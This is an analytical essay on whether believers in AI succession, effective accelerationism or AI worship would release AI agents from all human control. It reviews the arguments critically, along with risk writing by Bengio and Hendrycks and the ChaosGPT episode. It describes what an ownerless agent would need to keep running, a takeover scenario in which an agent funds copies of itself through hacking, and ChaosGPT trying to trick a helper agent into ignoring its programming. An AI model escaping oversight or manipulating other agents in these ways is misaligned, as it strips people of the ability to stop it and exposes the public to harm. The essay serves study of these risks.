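# Would believers in AI succession, acceleration or AI worship set AI agents free?

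## What does it mean to free an AI agent, and who might do it on principle?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions over many steps rather than only produce text. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can look up trains, buy a ticket and add the trip to a calendar. Ordinarily, a person or company sets the agent's task and can shut it down. Freeing an AI agent means deliberately arranging for it to keep running with nobody able or entitled to direct or stop it.

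People might free an AI agent for money, out of malice or for amusement. Writers on AI risk have also pointed to several beliefs that could lead someone to do it on principle. Successionists hold that AI replacing humanity as the dominant or only intelligence would be good, or at least acceptable. Effective accelerationists (e/acc for short), whose movement began online in 2022, want technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible with few restraints. AI-devotional movements treat AI as divine, as a coming god or as a source of revelation. A fourth belief, which can overlap with any of these, is that AI systems have rights because they are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. None of these beliefs by itself implies that anyone should free an agent.

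### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are a file of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers mostly keep their best weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can refuse a request or close a customer's account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), users can adapt such models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily, but they can also remove the guardrails. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that these guardrails are easy to get around because nobody controls access.

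Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score, the gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model released the same week in April, scored about 159, although their margins of error overlap.

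The size of the lag depends on the date and on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives an earlier estimate of around three months, from October 2025. The gap looks wider for hacking skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found the best open-weight model four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October 2026. The largest open-weight models need far more powerful hardware than a home computer, but Epoch's researchers found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

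So a person who wanted to free an agent could start from a model about as good as the best closed model of several months earlier, without stealing anything. To get the current best model, they would need someone with access to leak it.

### What an agent needs to run without an owner

To keep running, an AI agent needs more than its weights. It needs a machine that somebody owns or rents out, money to pay for that machine, and accounts for email, hosting and payments, all with companies that reserve the right to close them. There must also be nobody who can switch it off, which is hard to arrange because everything else it needs depends on other people. The company that rents out the server can shut it down, and a payment firm can freeze the funds. If the agent depends on a closed model, the developer can revoke access, and if it runs on a computer in somebody's home, that person can unplug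 it. These people may not know what they are hosting, but that is little protection, since they can still stop the agent when they find out.

Publishing a model's weights can look like freeing an agent, as can an agent's escape from a test environment, but neither fits the definition. Published weights are a file that does nothing until someone runs it, and that person is then in charge. An agent that escapes through its own actions is out of control, perhaps dangerously so, but nobody arranged the escape.

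### Five levels of action

People with the same conviction can act on it in very different ways. A scale from 0 to 4 distinguishes giving a sermon from releasing an AI agent. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Believes, speaks or worships | A retired teacher tells her reading group that machines will inherit the Earth and that she is glad of it. |
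| 1 | Advocates | A student collects signatures for a law against deleting AI agents. |
| 2 | Gives money or hardware to an agent that someone still controls | A programmer sends $500 to an online agent whose developer can shut it down at any time. |
| 3 | Attempts to remove human control | An engineer sets up an agent and tries to give up every means of stopping it, but the hosting company closes the account two days later. |
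| 4 | Brings about a working agent that nobody controls | The engineer's attempt succeeds, and a year later the agent is still running and still paying its bills, with no one able to stop it. |

At level 1, unlike level 0, the advocate wants other people to do something. At level 2, resources change hands. The line between levels 2 and 3 is the most open to dispute, because developers like to call their agents "autonomous" and donors may sincerely believe them. If the developer has kept a working off switch and intends to keep it, the gift stays at level 2 even if the agent is advertised as autonomous. The scale doesn't measure motive. A thief or a prankster can reach level 3 without believing anything in particular, so an account of any real case has to establish both what the person did and why.

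### How writers on AI risk state the worry

People who fear AI agents being freed on principle believe that a single release could do enormous damage and that someone's convictions will make them willing to carry it out.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, made a careful version of the first claim in his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He uses "potentially rogue AI" to mean any autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Bengio (2023) argues that if a recipe for such a system is found and becomes generally accessible, one or a few "genocidal humans" would be enough. People who want to commit mass violence are somewhat rare and generally lack the means today. A public recipe would give them the means, leaving only their rarity as a limit. Bengio says that no such system existed when he wrote, and that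 the language models of the time had little or no agency. But he points to the program Auto-GPT as a sign that turning a language model into an agent was a short step.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and a sufficiently advanced agent, in the paper's scenario, might use the same methods to pay for copies of itself in scattered data centres. The agent might then hijack humanoid robots and use them to spread biological weapons. The paper gives no data on how likely this is. The analogy is also loose, because North Korea's hackers have a state to shelter them and an agent without an owner does not. The argument depends almost entirely on the agent being capable, and *Superintelligence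 Strategy* itself calls the demonstrations up to 2025 "impotent".

Neither account really explains how a freed agent could cause a catastrophe when companies and governments would have agents too, many of them running on better models. The freed agent would have to defeat those agents, or at least do its damage before they could react. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly answer this by arguing that attackers hold the advantage in some fields. A new pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and water plants and power grids can run for years on software with known vulnerabilities. If they are right, an agent could do terrible harm without defeating the other agents overall. Even so, it would follow only that releasing a certain kind of agent might be enough to cause a catastrophe, not that releasing any agent would be.

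Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) state the claim about conviction most fully in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, written at the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. They write that some people might release powerful AIs because they want to hurt others, some because they think technology should advance faster, and some because they believe AIs are entitled to the rights and freedoms that people have. They call accelerationist sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology leaders. Their evidence is a handful of quotations from Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, all suggesting that AI may rightly or inevitably surpass or succeed us.

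The quotations show that some eminent people are comfortable with succession, but none of those quoted urges anyone to set an agent loose, so they sit at level 0 or 1 on the scale above. "Accelerationist" is also a poor label for them, because an accelerationist may have no interest in succession and want AI built as fast as possible precisely because they expect it to keep serving humans. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that people will grow attached to companion chatbots and that some will demand rights or autonomy for them. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but they cite no survey to support it, and demanding rights is still only advocacy. They also cite no case in which someone released an agent out of conviction. Their chapter opens with the historical example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack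 shows that religious conviction can lead to mass murder, but Aum wanted to bring about the end of the world, whereas someone who frees an agent for the agent's own sake may not expect anybody to get hurt.

Bengio describes a different set of people who might release an AI. They act from anger at injustice, from hatred (which he thinks may grow out of racism, conspiracy theories or religious cults), or from sociopathy or psychosis. He mentions religion only as a source of hatred, and none of these people wants the AI to flourish. He comes closer to a benevolent motive when he discusses researchers who are drawn to building human-like entities, with emotions and even consciousness, and recalls the scientist of horror fiction who feels like a parent to the creature. He is warning there about designing such entities rather than releasing them, but a sincere liberator would recognise the feeling.

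*Superintelligence Strategy* says less about ideology. Its example of an intentional loss of control is a rogue actor who unleashes an AI to do harm. But its table of problems that have no purely technical solution lists, under information security, the need to "prevent ideological leaks" next to the need to counter insider threats. Such a leak is the only way a believer could free an agent built on the best closed models.

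The newest of these works, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, humanity could lose control by ceasing to set its own goals. The paper discusses successionism and AI religion in this context, using Way of the Future, an attempt to found an AI church, as its example. Chin and colleagues think an ideology of handing goal-setting over to AIs "may soon gain traction". They cite published writing about successionism, an essay by the successionist Dan Faggella and press coverage of the church, which show that the ideas exist but not how many people hold them. They also note that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. The outcome they fear does not require anyone to free an AI agent. If the public came to defer to AI on every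 question of purpose, it would have given up control in their sense even if people could still switch every AI off.

### ChaosGPT

Hendrycks, writing with different co-authors in 2023 and 2025, both times used ChaosGPT as a real example of an unleashed agent. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that Bengio also mentions. Given a goal, Auto-GPT ran OpenAI's models in a loop to break the goal into steps, search the web, save notes to files as memory and start helper agents for parts of the job. On 5 April 2023 a user posted a video of ChaosGPT to YouTube. The Quint reported that its goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user ran it in "continuous mode", after an on-screen warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would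 not usually authorize".

ChaosGPT achieved very little. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the program googled the most destructive weapons, found a news article saying that the largest was the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961, and tweeted about it. It started a helper agent, which replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then generated a plan to trick the helper into ignoring its programming, and when that failed it went back to googling. Vice said its total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The audience then grew, and Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, counted over 119,000 views of the video within a week. On 9 April the account began trying to recruit internet personalities.

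Nobody had freed ChaosGPT. It ran through OpenAI's official service, according to the video description recorded by Know Your Meme, so OpenAI could have cut it off, and its user could have closed the program. Letting an agent act without asking permission at each step loosens control without giving it up. This case is level 2 because the user had given an agent a computer and accounts, but at least two parties could still stop it.

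The coverage gives no motive. The goals are those of a stock villain and have nothing to do with an AI's rights, its worthiness to succeed us or its divinity. The Vice reporter found it funny, but quoted a member of Auto-GPT's own chat forum who did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* treated it as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take an action alone, so the least cautious of them decides for everyone. That reading seems right, partly because this was among the first uses anyone made of Auto-GPT. If enough people have a new tool, one of them will soon do what the others have good reason to avoid, even without an ideological motive.

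This system was evidently harmless, so it is less clear what the same user would have done with one that could really hurt someone. Someone staging a stunt also has little reason to keep paying for an agent once the audience has left. They are likely to stop sooner than someone who believes the agent deserves its freedom, whose reason for paying doesn't depend on an audience.

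## What do successionists believe, and does it follow that AI agents should be freed?

Successionists seem to have the most direct reason of anyone who might free an AI agent on principle. If they are content for AI to replace humanity, they shouldn't mind an agent that no human can switch off. But they mostly write about machines far more advanced than today's agents, and they disagree about whether an AI must first show that it deserves to take over.

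### From mind children to worthy successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its family metaphor in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He compared the machines of his day to newborns that needed constant attention. He expected them to become as complex as humans within a century and then go far beyond us, and he thought we could be proud when they called themselves our descendants. He also imagined how people could join them. A robot surgeon would write a program that simulated the top layer of a patient's brain, then let the patient switch between the tissue and the program until they noticed no difference. The surgeon would then remove that layer and start on the next, until the whole mind ran on a computer.

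Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, was gloomier. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he forecast a war over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike machines far more intelligent than humans. "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists. He expected the war to kill billions of people. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, although he accepted that artilects might exterminate humanity. He based his forecast on how he imagined each camp would reason, so it is weak evidence of what real people would do.

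The philosopher Derek Shiller made the careful academic case in a 2017 article, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement". He starts from a modest principle that if we can give future generations a much better world with a comparatively small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He then supposes that people will be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. In that case, he argues, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to beings with better lives. His argument depends on our being able to choose what the successors are like, and someone who sets loose an agent they barely understand has chosen very little about it.

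Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is known as a successionist through other people's accounts of him. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's source is the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which he recalled the argument. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay from October 2025, adds that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to let the best minds win.

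Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in March 2025, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that AI succession is inevitable. He says that no single authority speaks for humanity, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. He expects the most intelligent beings to hold the most power in the long run, so he thinks we should prepare for succession rather than resist it. In interview excerpts on Slashdot, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

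Dan Faggella, who runs the AI market research company Emerj, thinks a "worthy successor" to humanity needs more than intelligence and power. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his written definition, in which such a successor surpasses humanity as a whole in capability, intelligence, ability to stay alive and "(subsequently)" moral value. In conversation, Faggella has described it more simply as an intelligence you would feel comfortable handing the keys to the future. He leaves others free to set their own conditions, or to say that no successor could ever be worthy.

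### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name nobody except the keynote speakers, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

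In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, possibly the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He thought it was too narrow to tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". The audience applauded loudly.

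Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests agreed on little else. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve humans and keep some version of humanity going. Others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist proposed asking AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then taking it "off the leash", so that it controlled its own evolution and therefore ours. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said he would be fine with no humans surviving. He reasoned that because AIs learned from human text, the human spirit would in a sense live on.

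The biologist came closest to talking about freeing an AI, but he was describing a step to take with a future system after it had solved an enormous scientific problem. His remark, made over a drink on a hotel balcony, counts as speech, which is level 0 on the scale. Because Faggella chose the guests, the evening is better evidence of the range of views called successionism than of how common any of them is.

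### The argument for replacement

The people described so far have different temperaments and different pictures of the future, but most of them would probably accept something like this:

1. Moral value lies in minds, in what they experience and do, and not in belonging to a particular species.
2. AI minds could one day hold much more of that value than human minds do.
3. So a future in which AI replaced humanity could be better than one in which humans stayed in charge.

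There are good reasons to accept the first premise. If we met a species of wise and affectionate aliens, few people would say that their suffering didn't matter because they weren't human. Page made this point when, according to Vox, he accused Musk of being a "speciesist". Faggella also uses the word, and compares favoring one's own species to other ways of favoring one's own kind that people used to find natural and now look down on.

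Samuel's main objection is that value is always value to someone, with no cosmic vantage point to assign it, and humans are valuable to humans. A successionist can reply that a conscious AI would be someone too, and that its life would be valuable to it. That reply seems incomplete to me, because Samuel's objection also implies that without a cosmic judge, nobody could oblige humanity to make way. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued similarly in his essay "The Human Prejudice" that people can care about humanity because it is theirs, without first showing that it matters to the universe.

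Faggella largely concedes this. In May 2024 he told the host of the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things at least as well as a human) that putting humans first was natural. He also thought it was a rational way to value what we already have, since posthuman minds don't exist yet.

Futurism accuses successionists of contradicting themselves, because they treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that conscious beings have an important place in the universe. This objection is less convincing, because someone can think that conscious minds matter enormously and that humans are only one kind. But since humans are conscious, the successionists' own premise implies that the deaths of living humans would be a real loss that something would have to outweigh.

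The second premise depends on whether a machine can be conscious. Moravec's surgeon helps make this plausible, because if the patient notices no change at any step, it is hard to say when the mind could have disappeared. A sceptic will answer that the program is designed to reproduce what the brain tissue did, including the patient's reports of noticing no change, so the reports would sound the same whether or not the patient was still conscious, and nobody has a test that settles this.

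Several people who are open to succession therefore make consciousness a condition. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, Faggella's podcast interview with the British astrophysicist, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs have nothing like and AIs may not need. The essay also calls for successors that are distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and that care about art and philosophy. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics, because that would help it make them, but it might have no use for music.

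A successionist can fairly say that uncertainty about consciousness doesn't refute the second premise, which claims only that AI minds *could* hold more value. But that uncertainty makes acting on the premise much riskier, because on this view a galaxy of brilliant machines that feel nothing would be worth nothing.

Successionists also need a further argument for replacing humanity. If AI minds would be wonderful, that is a reason to create them, but the universe has a lot of room, and humans and AIs might live side by side. Shiller supplies one by supposing that humans and artificial beings would compete for the planet's resources. Faggella doubts that humans would last, because an AI that kept developing would also keep changing its values, and he finds it unreasonable to expect concern for humans to survive every change. Even if he is right to expect replacement after a handover, that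 isn't a reason to want it.

### What a liberator would have to add

Suppose the argument succeeds. It still says only that some future replacement could be good. To get from there to releasing an agent now, a person needs several more premises:

4. Today's agents are minds of this valuable kind, or releasing them helps to bring such minds about.
5. Freedom is good for them.
6. One person's release makes a difference that wouldn't have come about anyway.
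7. One person may make this decision for everybody else.

Today's agents come nowhere near meeting Faggella's own criteria for a successor. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said he would want a successor to be conscious and not fixed on a single narrow goal. He would also want it to be able to explain ideas that humans could never have discovered, and to give him a taste of its richer experiences, perhaps through a device connected to his brain. He also wanted technology so advanced that it would look like magic.

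It's hard to see how releasing an agent would help create such a mind. Developers make better AI by training new models in very expensive data centres. A freed agent running a copy of an open-weight model would have to spend its money renting a server, and that copy would be one of many identical ones. Working at an AI company would be a better way for a successionist to speed up progress, and it is legal and well paid.

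Someone might instead believe that today's agents suffer because humans control them. That would be a reason to free them, but it has little to do with succession. A person could believe it and still want humans to run the world forever, just as someone can want to free animals from laboratories without wanting animals to govern.

Sutton's comparison with children is the best argument that freedom would be good for an AI. Few of us would want parents to have an off switch for a child. But parents control young children in almost every other way, and it would be terrible for a parent to put a newborn out on the street in the name of freedom. Moravec's picture of newborn machines suggests the same about AI. A freed agent would also have to pay its bills from the first day, with whatever work it could get. An agent that survived by spamming or defrauding people wouldn't obviously be flourishing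 or becoming anything worthy.

Releasing an agent could also harm the cause. Faggella told the Future of Life Institute that he didn't expect governments to agree on rules for AI until an AI had hurt people in a way nobody could ignore, and he hoped that this wouldn't come too late. If he is right about governments, someone who freed an agent that then did serious damage might bring about the controls they wanted to prevent. De Garis's Terrans would see the damage as a reason for those controls.

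### How much is hurrying worth?

People who believe succession is inevitable have less reason to think their own actions matter. If Sutton is right that the most intelligent beings will end up in power whatever anyone does, a person who frees AI agents on their own can affect only the timing of succession or what the successors are like.

Hurrying is worth very little to someone who cares about the total value of the future. Suppose that a good successor civilisation would last a billion years, with its value spread evenly over that time. Starting it ten years early would add one part in 100 million to its total value. If the rush raises the chance of a worthless successor by more than about one in 100 million, it does more harm than good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar result in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He calculated that, on utilitarian assumptions, cutting the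 risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

A successionist in a hurry can reasonably reply that humanity might destroy itself first and leave no successor. Suppose the risk of that is one in a thousand each year. Bringing succession forward by ten years would then avoid roughly a 1% chance of losing everything, which would justify hurrying as long as it raised the chance of a bad successor by less than about one percentage point. These numbers are only illustrative, and a higher yearly risk would strengthen the case for hurrying. But the calculation assumes that freeing an agent brings succession forward by ten years, and freeing one agent built on a model that thousands of other people can already run probably wouldn't bring it forward by even a day.

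### Deciding for everyone, and for good

Shiller writes about what "we" should do, but a person who frees an agent decides alone, and most of those affected would refuse if asked. It is fair to complain that AI companies also make decisions for everybody without a vote, but that doesn't give anyone else permission to do the same. The unilateralist's curse, which the Center for AI Safety saw in ChaosGPT, applies here too, because the person confident enough to act alone is often the one who has made a mistake.

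Critics add that replacement can't be undone. If humanity waits too long, it can still hand over to AI later, but if it hands over and the successors turn out to be unconscious or cruel, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. A successionist can reply that waiting has its own irreversible risks. Humanity could die out in the meantime, or it could get so good at controlling AI that it never gives up control, even over minds that deserve better. Both are possible, but they are reasons to think harder about when and how to hand over.

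How much this objection matters for a single release depends on how powerful the agent is. An agent that can barely pay for its server is not going to replace humanity, and somebody will probably switch it off. Releasing a weak agent is easier to reverse but does less for succession, so a liberator who wanted to make a real difference would need an agent powerful enough for a mistake to be permanent.

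### Faggella on speed and governance

London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor* describes a three-by-three grid that Faggella uses to separate the future people want from the methods they would use to reach it. People can want to preserve humanity as it is, to improve it with AI in its service, or to let intelligence rise far beyond it. To get there, they can favour tight control, cooperation or complete freedom. A person can therefore want AI to far surpass humanity and also want governments to control every step.

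Faggella is roughly in that position. When the Future of Life Institute interviewer asked whether his view meant racing to build superintelligence, he answered "Not at all". He objected to taking the first thing that looked like strong AI and making it as powerful as possible, because he wanted a worthy successor, not just any successor. He called the race between AI companies dangerous and blamed the founders' incentives rather than their characters, since each founder keeps building because they would rather die by their own machine than by a rival's.

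His remedy is for countries to agree on areas where AI research could go ahead, such as curing diseases, and to require openness about work in the more dangerous areas. He thought the United Nations was probably the natural place for this, though he wasn't optimistic that it would happen or that it would work. His podcast, The Trajectory, also has a series on AGI governance, which includes *Connor Leahy*, an episode whose subtitle is about slamming the brakes on the arms race. In January 2026 he was still discussing which kinds of succession to avoid, in a conversation published in *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026).

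So a follower of Faggella has good reasons to leave today's agents under control. But his position has weak points that a less patient reader could exploit. In the definition Sutner quotes, moral value comes "subsequently", after capability and the ability to survive, which might lead someone to treat power as proof of worth. A sufficiently clever and manipulative AI could also stage most of what he tests for. It could tell him astonishing things, perform wonders and feed pleasant experiences into his brain while lying about its goals. And he said on Sutner's podcast that he didn't think humans would have much control over how they faded out, which could make careful planning look pointless.

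Page's version, as others report it, gives much more support to someone who wants to free AI agents. If the best minds are the ones that win, nobody has to examine an AI before releasing it, because the release is the test. But this changes the meaning of "best", since an AI could win by being ruthless, or by copying itself faster than anything else, and have no experiences at all. The Wall Street Journal essay excerpted on Slashdot calls this reasoning a version of "might makes right". A successionist who began by saying that value lies in minds can't consistently accept whatever wins, because the winner might not have a mind in the sense that matters.

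### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who considers successionism false and dangerous, has proposed an explanation of why it spreads that doesn't depend on whether it is true. He treats ideas as things people copy from one another and change along the way. In his account, the ideas that spread often relieve some discomfort in the people who adopt them.

Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and continuing to build it is uncomfortable because they want to think of themselves as good people. It is also sad to imagine human skill and effort becoming pointless, and frightening to imagine extinction. People like to be on the winning side, too, and centuries of experience have taught them that technology usually makes life better. Successionism deals with all of this, because if AI is our rightful heir, then its builders are heroes,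 the outcome is a happy one, and there was never any point in resisting.

Kulveit thinks successionist ideology is mostly made from older ideas. Some belittle humanity, some raise the moral status of AI, and some are claims to know where history is going, which many destructive ideologies have also made. He also thinks chatbots now help spread it. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious and to need protection tend to talk about partnership between humans and AI, which is a softer version of the same idea.

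Kulveit's account can be tested. The discomfort should be greatest among people who work on advanced AI or know those who do, and it should grow as AGI seems to get closer, so successionism should be most common among those people and become more common over time. It would count against his account if people with no connection to AI held the view just as often, if most successionists had never worried about AI and so had no discomfort to relieve, or if they readily gave up the view after losing an argument about consciousness. He offers no survey on these points.

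The history of the idea is a mild problem for Kulveit. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people expected AGI soon, and Shiller reached his conclusion through moral philosophy. Kulveit could answer that he is explaining why the idea catches on, not who first had it. A more serious problem is that it is easy to explain any belief one dislikes in this way. For example, people who fear AI may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in the essay excerpted on Slashdot, describes AI researchers who think that favouring people over AI is itself a "mind virus". Neither side can settle whether an AI could be a worthy successor by explaining away the other's beliefs.

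If Kulveit is right, though, people who take up successionism because it lets them build AI with a clear conscience already have what they wanted from it. They can go on doing their jobs, and that motive gives them no reason to set an agent free.

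## What does effective accelerationism ask its followers to do?

Unlike most successionists, effective accelerationists tell people what to do now. They want followers to build technology, invest in it and resist anyone who tries to slow it down. The movement's founders also wrote that they didn't much mind whether intelligence stayed biological, so critics suspect they would happily let humans lose control of AI.

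### Nick Land's accelerationism

E/acc takes half its name from accelerationism, an older and darker set of ideas. In the 1990s the English philosopher Nick Land was a leading figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* describes the group's mixture of cyberpunk, science fiction, drugs, posthumanism and continental philosophy. Land treated capitalism as something like an intelligence that was using people to build itself and would eventually not need them. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in his essay "Meltdown". Philosophy for Life quotes the journalist Andy Beckett, who says accelerationists want to speed up technology and capitalism massively, either because this is best for humanity or because there is no alternative. E/acc inherited both of these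 very different reasons.

### The argument from physics

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, launched e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Several users replied to ask what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the physics behind it in a long list of short points. Bayeslord, Verdon's co-founder, was still anonymous at the end of 2023.

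The argument starts from the fact that living things take in free energy (energy that can do useful work) and give off heat, which raises the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of their surroundings. Jezos and bayeslord borrow the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, the theory that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and using it. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

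They derive everything else from this. Two organisms use more energy than one, so life copies itself and evolves. Intelligence adapts faster than evolution, since an animal can learn in a week where the fruit grows, while evolution would need many generations. Consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough. Companies and states are bigger organisms made of many minds, and markets direct resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation as a whole. They therefore see capitalism as a form of intelligence too, and note that Land had already emphasised this idea.

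The word "exponentially" comes from a real result in physics, but a narrower one than they make it sound. Physicists can compare the probability of a small system following some path with the probability of it following the same path backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is a constant of nature. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse. This helps explain why eggs break and never unbreak, but it doesn't show that a process producing a lot of entropy is more likely than a different process producing less. England's theory does compare different outcomes, but the energy a system dissipates is only one factor. The outcome also depends on how easily the matter can reach it and how much energy the matter ends up storing. The theory is very far from supporting a forecast that markets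 will beat regulators or machines will beat humans.

The argument about markets doesn't depend on the physics. Jezos and bayeslord think no government can know enough about a complex economy to steer it well. They argue that information loses accuracy as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. They would rather have many people try different things, and they cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which links how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much its members differ in fitness. In a market, for example, customers can't reward a better loaf if every bakery sells the same one.

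This is mostly right about bakeries, because when one closes, its customers can go to another. But selection only works if others survive the failures and do better. If one failed experiment could kill everybody, as an engineered pathogen might, encouraging more varied experiments makes it more likely that someone runs the fatal one.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also contains the line that critics quote most, that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The founders argue that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and that working directly on the technology for this is one of the best things a person can do. They attribute this post-human outlook only to "parts of e/acc", and name Beff as an example. They also dismiss the worry, which many successionists take seriously, that the winning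 machines might feel nothing. They claim that such "zombies" would lose out to conscious minds, but the *Notes* offer no evidence for this.

### Why follow the will of the universe?

Even if the physics were right, people would still need a reason to help the process along. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc aims to follow "the will of the universe", and a reader objected in the comments with a story about a doctor. The doctor could treat a woman's cancer but declines, explaining that the universe wills that the nitrogen in her body should nourish younger living things. What he says about nitrogen may be true, but it gives no reason to let her die.

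In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon said that people can join the acceleration or "get left behind", and must "grow or die". But if resistance were hopeless, nobody would need a movement to defeat it. Verdon answers that beliefs help bring about the futures they describe, so a movement of optimists makes growth more likely. That may well be true, but then the future depends partly on what people choose, and they can't work out from physics what they should choose.

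He also refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone, because he thinks civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to predict. Yet he is confident that the laws of physics make a "better and grander" future likely. He could reconcile these claims by saying that physics gives the general direction and leaves the details open, but on the scale of the universe those details include whether humanity survives.

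His other reply is more convincing. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the process that produced us is good, and that people who cherish consciousness have a responsibility to spread it. He also mentioned the many future humans a larger civilisation could support. This is an ordinary, respectable moral view, and it fills the gap that the doctor's story exposes, but it makes the physics unnecessary. Bostrom's calculation about delay and catastrophe also suggests that going as fast as possible could put those future humans at risk.

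### Build, invest, deregulate

Another founding post, "What the F* is e/acc", lists four goals for civilisation: to harness more energy (mainly from nuclear fission in the short term), to increase human flourishing through larger populations and economic growth, to create AGI, and to travel to other planets and stars.

For individuals, the motto is "Keep building". Verdon advises people to start companies, because a profitable company can sustain itself, while a nonprofit stops when its money runs out. Following his own advice, he left Google, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. His company, Extropic, designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics. He also admires billionaires, because he thinks people who have invested well should have more to invest.

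Verdon wants "separation of AI and state". He fears that large AI companies will use safety rules to shut out their rivals and then share a monopoly with the government, and he counts this among the biggest existential risks. He wants to spread control of AI over many organisations, because people can become corrupt or sell out. He compares this to quantum computing, where engineers spread each piece of information over many fragile quantum bits so that no single fault can destroy it. His example of a fragile system is OpenAI, which a few board members nearly brought down in November 2023 by firing its chief executive.

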